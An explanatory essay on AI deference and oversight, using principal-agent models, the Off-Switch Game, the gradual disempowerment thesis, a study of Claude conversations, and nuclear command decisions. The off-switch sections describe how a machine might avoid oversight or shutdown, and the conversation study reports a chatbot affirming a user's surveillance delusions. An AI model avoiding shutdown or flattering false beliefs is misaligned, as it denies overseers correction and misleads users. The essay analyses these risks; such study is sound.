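An organisation can lose control over its decisions even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens in companies, where people at the top of the hierarchy often control little of what happens below them. Shareholders elect the board, for example, but top executives may dominate it while themselves approving whatever their divisions propose.

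They argue that control depends on knowledge as well as rank. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has good reason not to if the subordinate knows much more and mostly wants the same things.

### A boss, an adviser and the facts

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the formal authority to choose a project, and an adviser can only recommend one. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody would choose at random. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the adviser with probability e. With probability α, the adviser's favourite project is also the best one for the principal.

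If the principal learns the facts, the principal picks the best project whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser learns them, the principal approves the adviser's choice, because a project that is probably good is better than none. If neither learns them, nothing happens. The adviser therefore determines the outcome whenever the adviser is informed and the principal is not:

adviser's real authority = (1 − E) × e

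In the benefits office, the office is the principal and the software is the adviser. The software doesn't need interests of its own. Here α is the share of cases in which the software favours the option the office would choose if it knew the facts.

Learning the facts takes effort. Suppose the best project is worth 1, the adviser's favourite is worth nothing when interests differ, and effort costs E²/2, so each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. The principal's payoff is then:

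payoff = E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2

This is highest when E = 1 − eα. The better the adviser, the less the principal gains from investigating. The table shows what happens when a better adviser replaces a weaker one, and when the better adviser's interests then drift from the principal's unnoticed.

| | Weaker adviser | Better adviser | Better adviser, unnoticed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser learns the facts (e) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
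| Interests agree (α) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Principal learns the facts (E) | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adviser's real authority | 0.225 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Principal approves a wrong project | 2% | 7% | 36% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The better adviser has more than three times as much real authority as the weaker one, although the rules about who decides have not changed. The principal has no reason to regret this, since the payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.83.

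In the last column, α has fallen to 0.5. This could happen if the supplier adjusted the software to prevent overpayments, or if more claimants took irregular jobs that the software handles badly. The principal investigates as little as before, approves a wrong project 36% of the time and loses about a third of the payoff.

Most of that loss comes from having a worse adviser, which attention alone wouldn't fix. A principal who noticed the drift would go back to E = 0.55 and get 0.60, so failing to notice it accounts for only about 0.06 of the loss. Even with the drift unnoticed, the principal does slightly better than with the weaker adviser after the same drift (0.51), so the model doesn't support choosing the weaker one.

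The drift could last partly because the principal sees that the adviser has recommended a wrong project only when both of them know the facts. With the better adviser, this happens in about 17 of every 1,000 decisions before the drift and 86 afterwards. An office that counted these cases would soon notice the increase, but it might miss the change if it treated each case as an isolated mistake. As the adviser approaches perfection, E and the office's chance of finding out that something has gone wrong both fall towards zero.

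The model also assumes that investigating never gets harder, but people who stop checking may lose the skill to check. Suppose this loss doubles the cost of effort. Noticing the drift would then hardly help the principal, who would raise E only to 0.275 and receive a payoff of 0.526, compared with 0.518 for carrying on without noticing.

These figures hold the adviser's knowledge fixed. In the original model, the adviser also chooses how hard to work at gathering information, and works less hard if the boss interferes too much. Interference doesn't have this effect on software, so the simpler version probably describes it better.

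### When a better machine makes people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to AI but gave the machine a different role. Their AI works for the organisation, and an employee, such as a truck driver or a hiring manager, may put in less effort because of it. The employee knows that the AI will often settle the matter, so the better the AI is, the less the employee gains from working out the answer. Athey and her colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

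An organisation can then be worse off with a good AI than with none. In one version of their model, the AI has the final say and finds the best option with probability E, while the employee finds an answer with probability 1 − E. If the employee's preferred option is worth 0.9 to the organisation and the best option is worth 1, the organisation gets:

payoff = E + (1 − E)² × 0.9

Without the AI, the payoff is 0.9. It falls to about 0.72 with an AI that finds the best option 44% of the time, and returns to 0.9 only when the AI finds it about 89% of the time. An organisation in this position might deliberately use a less reliable AI. It might even choose one with a bias that employees dislike, so that they work harder to keep decisions away from it.

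This example is extreme, because it assumes that the employee would always find an answer without the AI. Athey and colleagues also show that better AI always helps if people's effort responds only weakly to it. Experiments are needed to test how strongly effort responds. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help, and those given better AI were less accurate than those given worse AI. That fits the theory, although one experiment with recruiters can't show how common the problem is.

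Giving people formal authority doesn't remove the problem. If the AI's choices are good enough for the employee, the employee has a reason to make less effort, even with the right to decide. *AI as Strategist*, which models how organisations set strategy, similarly finds that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. People may follow its advice without being required to.

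### What a veto is worth

An official who must approve each decision has a veto, but it is valuable only if the official uses it on the right cases. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this from the machine's side in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

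Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Stopping it gives 0.

| Who reviews the action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Someone who stops every bad case and no good one | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Someone who stops half the bad cases and no good one | 9 − 0.05 × 50 = 6.5 |
| Someone who always approves | 4 |
| Someone who stops half of all cases at random | 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 2 |

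A perfect reviewer adds 5 and one who always approves adds nothing, although both have the same right to veto. The random reviewer does harm by stopping too many good actions. In this example, a veto helps only if five times the share of bad actions stopped exceeds nine times the share of good actions stopped.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the person overseeing it is rational. Such a person lets only good actions go ahead, so the robot does at least as well by waiting for the person's decision. If the robot is unsure whether its action is good, waiting is strictly better.

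That reasoning holds only if the person's answer contains information. If the reviewer always approves, the robot learns nothing from the answer, and waiting is no better than acting. If waiting also takes a little time, a robot that cares only about the person's interests should go ahead without asking. Over-reliance can therefore remove a well-meaning machine's reason to accept oversight. A poor enough reviewer gives it a reason to avoid oversight, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

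Today's AI systems are not built to reason like this robot, and building them that way would have a drawback. A machine that is more uncertain than it should be is less useful because it keeps asking about things it could safely do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows, and found that a helpful machine may then sometimes avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. The cause is the person's lack of knowledge, as it is for Aghion and Tirole's principal.

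### From one office to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control in small steps, without any sudden leap in AI or AI systems plotting together.

They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also have influence because the systems can't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to keep enough people reasonably content.

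If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that use them will outcompete those that don't. Wages would fund a shrinking share of spending, so businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. AI systems could also provide most of people's stories, news and companionship, and ideas could spread even if people didn't find them useful.

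People might try to use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this would get harder as the changes reinforced each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, win friendlier laws, and make even more money. People who got most of their news through AI systems might also find it harder to organise against this.

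Kulveit and colleagues' boldest claim is that the loss of human control could be "effectively irreversible". Terrible regimes have fallen partly because they depended on people who could refuse to work or fight. A state with AI workers and AI security forces would not have that weakness. The researchers believe the result could be as bad as human extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

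Replacing people is different from deferring to machines, but the two are connected. Checking too much puts an organisation at a competitive disadvantage. In the Aghion and Tirole example, a principal who got the better adviser but kept investigating at the old rate would earn 0.76 rather than 0.83. Such a company would fall behind its competitors every year that nothing went wrong. After an unnoticed drift, it would outperform them by about the same margin, but it might have lost its customers by then.

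### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower and more ordinary change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies fully, and that human work will increasingly consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Slow adoption would give societies time to respond. But supervising AI protects human control only if the supervisor does more than click "approve", so their forecast about human work depends on people solving the problem of over-reliance.

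In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". This challenges the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, because if large organisations can't run without people, people keep the leverage that comes from being needed. Farrell and Shalizi also complain that 1990s science fiction about superintelligent machines still shapes the debate, but this is a weaker objection to the scenario, which needs no sudden superintelligence.

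The economist Roger Myerson worries more about which people end up in charge. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless societies strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. If a few people own the machines and direct them competently, most of humanity has lost control to those people rather than to AI. The remedies would be different, since better oversight of the machines wouldn't help people who have no say in what the machines are used for.

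A state may also keep serving its citizens once it no longer needs their labour. Many governments that depend on oil revenue treat their people badly, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. It already had strong institutions by then, which suggests that the order of events matters. Citizens who secure their rights and a share of the profits while the economy still needs them may be able to keep both.

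Another reply is that people could ask AI systems for help. If each person had a capable and honest assistant, it could warn them that a proposed law would weaken their influence. Kulveit and colleagues don't think it is enough for individual systems to do what their designers intend, because the pressure comes from competition between organisations. They are right that a loyal assistant can't stop a person's employer from replacing them. But informed people can change the rules of competition, as they did by banning child labour, so good assistants might help more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

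Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible route to losing final human control, and several parts of it are plausible on their own. Their claim that the loss would be irreversible requires that AI replaces nearly all human work, that each system fails to correct the others, and that nobody acts in the years in between. They haven't shown how likely these conditions are.

### How often people hand over their judgement

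The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that, in countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier. It describes recruiters and credit officers who approve a final decision after AI has ranked the options and filtered the evidence. The OECD figures, however, don't measure how many employees at firms that use AI defer to it.

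The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for something close to deference. It examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and rated them for three risks: that the chatbot would distort a person's picture of reality, that the person would hand over their moral judgements, and that the person would let it make personal decisions or write messages that ought to reflect their own values.

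Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical example, the chatbot kept confirming a person's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

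The raters also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018% (roughly 270), people had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it wrote and then regretted it, sometimes because the words didn't feel like theirs. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

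The figures could also be too high, because a few rating mistakes matter a lot when something is this rare. A rater that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. The researchers report that over 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is good but not precise enough to tell whether the true rate is 0.02% or 0.08%.

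Even a low rate can affect many people. If a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, 0.076% would be 76,000 of them.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when people had visibly come to regret an action, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer that trained a chatbot to maximise such ratings could easily make the problem worse. However, when the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it did not strongly encourage or discourage the risky conversations.

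The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise is hard to interpret, because the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The study is therefore reassuring about extreme cases among consumers, but it wouldn't capture an official who quietly approves every recommendation.

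### Decisions with minutes to spare

Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give a subordinate more real authority, because a boss in a hurry can't investigate. Suppose time pressure, which is greatest in war, quadruples the cost of effort in their model. With the better adviser, the principal would learn the facts only about 5% of the time, and the adviser's real authority would rise from 0.73 to 0.86.

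For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

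Reports from actual wars are harder to verify. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each target but often had time to learn little that could have changed the decision.

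Nuclear weapons leave the least room for error. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and detecting and assessing it takes part of that time, so a leader might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to respond.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. Petrov had time to think, another source of evidence, the knowledge to interpret it and the nerve to contradict the machine. An officer who had watched the system work perfectly for ten years might not have doubted it.

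Governments have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out such decisions.

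These promises would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which is valuable, but they do much less to prevent deference. A president who has six minutes left to decide, and hears that an AI system puts the probability of an attack at 99%, would have full formal authority but hardly any means of disagreeing. The American wording is better on this point than the agreement with China because it also covers the people who inform the decision. But an analyst in a warning centre can defer to a machine as easily as a president can. The most reliable protection is probably to reduce the need for speed, for example by keeping weapons that can survive a first strike, so that nobody has to decide before the facts are known.

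Speed can also be a good reason to delegate. A ship under attack from fast missiles may have only seconds to shoot them down, and a sailor who insisted on approving each shot could get the crew killed. But destroying an incoming missile by mistake does little harm, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and nobody could take it back.

### Delegating decisions and keeping goals

The numbers don't support a general rule that people should defer less. The principal in the first example gains most from having the better adviser. Where software is the better judge, having officials defer less would make more families lose their housing support, and helping officials feel in control seems a poor reason to accept that.

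People also often lose skills without losing anything important. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation system. That person still chooses the destination, and the system only works out the route.

On this view, people can delegate any number of decisions as long as they keep control over the goals. Governments already do something similar when they set an inflation target and leave interest rates to a central bank. A council could decide who deserves housing support and how much, then let software apply the rules. If voters disliked the results, they could elect a council that would change the rules. This is a good answer for decisions with a clear rule and a measurable result, which probably make up most of the work in a benefits office.

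It is harder to apply when people can't state their goals in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person can't write down everything they want. A council that tells its software to reduce fraud and pay valid claims quickly has not said how many honest families may wait a month so that the office can catch one cheat. Somebody has to decide that, and if officials follow the software, its designers may already have decided it without meaning to.

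Advisers can also influence goals. The statisticians followed an AI agent's randomly assigned lean on 86% of their analytical decisions, and many adopted its view of what "productivity" should mean, although that was a question about what the cooperative wanted. A council that asks the same software to run a scheme, report on how well it is working and suggest next year's targets may end up agreeing with every suggestion. The council would still formally set its goals, much as an official still formally decides a claim.

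Delegation therefore works best when people form their goals with some help from outside the system that carries them out. This help could be as simple as a council meeting where claimants describe what happened to them.

### What keeps delegation reversible

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation, in which a boss lets a subordinate act without permission but can step in later, at a cost. A sensible boss intervenes only when the loss from a bad decision is greater than the cost of reversing it. If stepping in costs 20, the boss will tolerate a loss of 10 but not one of 50. If the cost rises to 60, the boss will tolerate both. The boss has the same rights in both cases, but when using them costs more, the subordinate can make worse decisions without being overruled.

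Relying on a machine can make switching it off more harmful. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and the software starts to get 5% of them wrong instead of 1%, which means 40 more wrong decisions a week. The office has kept only enough trained staff to decide 200 claims a week by hand, and it would need six months to hire and train more. A responsible manager could well leave the faulty software on, because switching it off would leave about 20,800 families waiting for a decision by the end of the six months, while leaving it on would give about 1,040 more families a wrong decision.

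The manager has other options, such as using the 200 decisions a week for the claims most likely to be wrong. But the office can no longer simply take back control, even though it could turn off the software in a minute.

To keep delegation reversible, someone has to notice when the machine gets worse, which requires regular checks that don't rely on the machine's own reports. The opinion piece *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) calls for organisations to separate the powers that algorithms hold. In the benefits office, that could mean never letting the software that recommends refusals also judge whether those refusals were right. Two systems built on the same model would be a poor separation, since they might make the same mistakes.

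The office also needs enough people who can still do the work, or a quick way to get them. It should know how many claims it could decide by hand and how long it would take to increase that number, though it doesn't need to be able to decide them all. Having staff run the office without the software for a week each year would show this more reliably than a written plan. The cost of leaving must also stay reasonable, so the office should own its records in a form that other software can read and avoid contracts that make it expensive to change supplier.

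Someone with the authority to stop the machine must also be willing to do it. Managers who chose the software, or who have promised savings from it, may be the last to admit that it has failed. To make the decision less embarrassing, the office could agree in advance to suspend the software for the affected claims if officials find more than a certain number of errors in a monthly sample, until someone outside the team has reviewed it.

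Finally, people need time to correct a mistake before the harm becomes permanent. An office can make up for wrongly refusing a claim by paying it a month late, with an apology and compensation, but not if the family has already lost its home. To allow time for corrections, the office could let the software approve claims on its own but hold refusals until an official has read the file. This would mean some extra work and some overpayments, most of which the office could recover.
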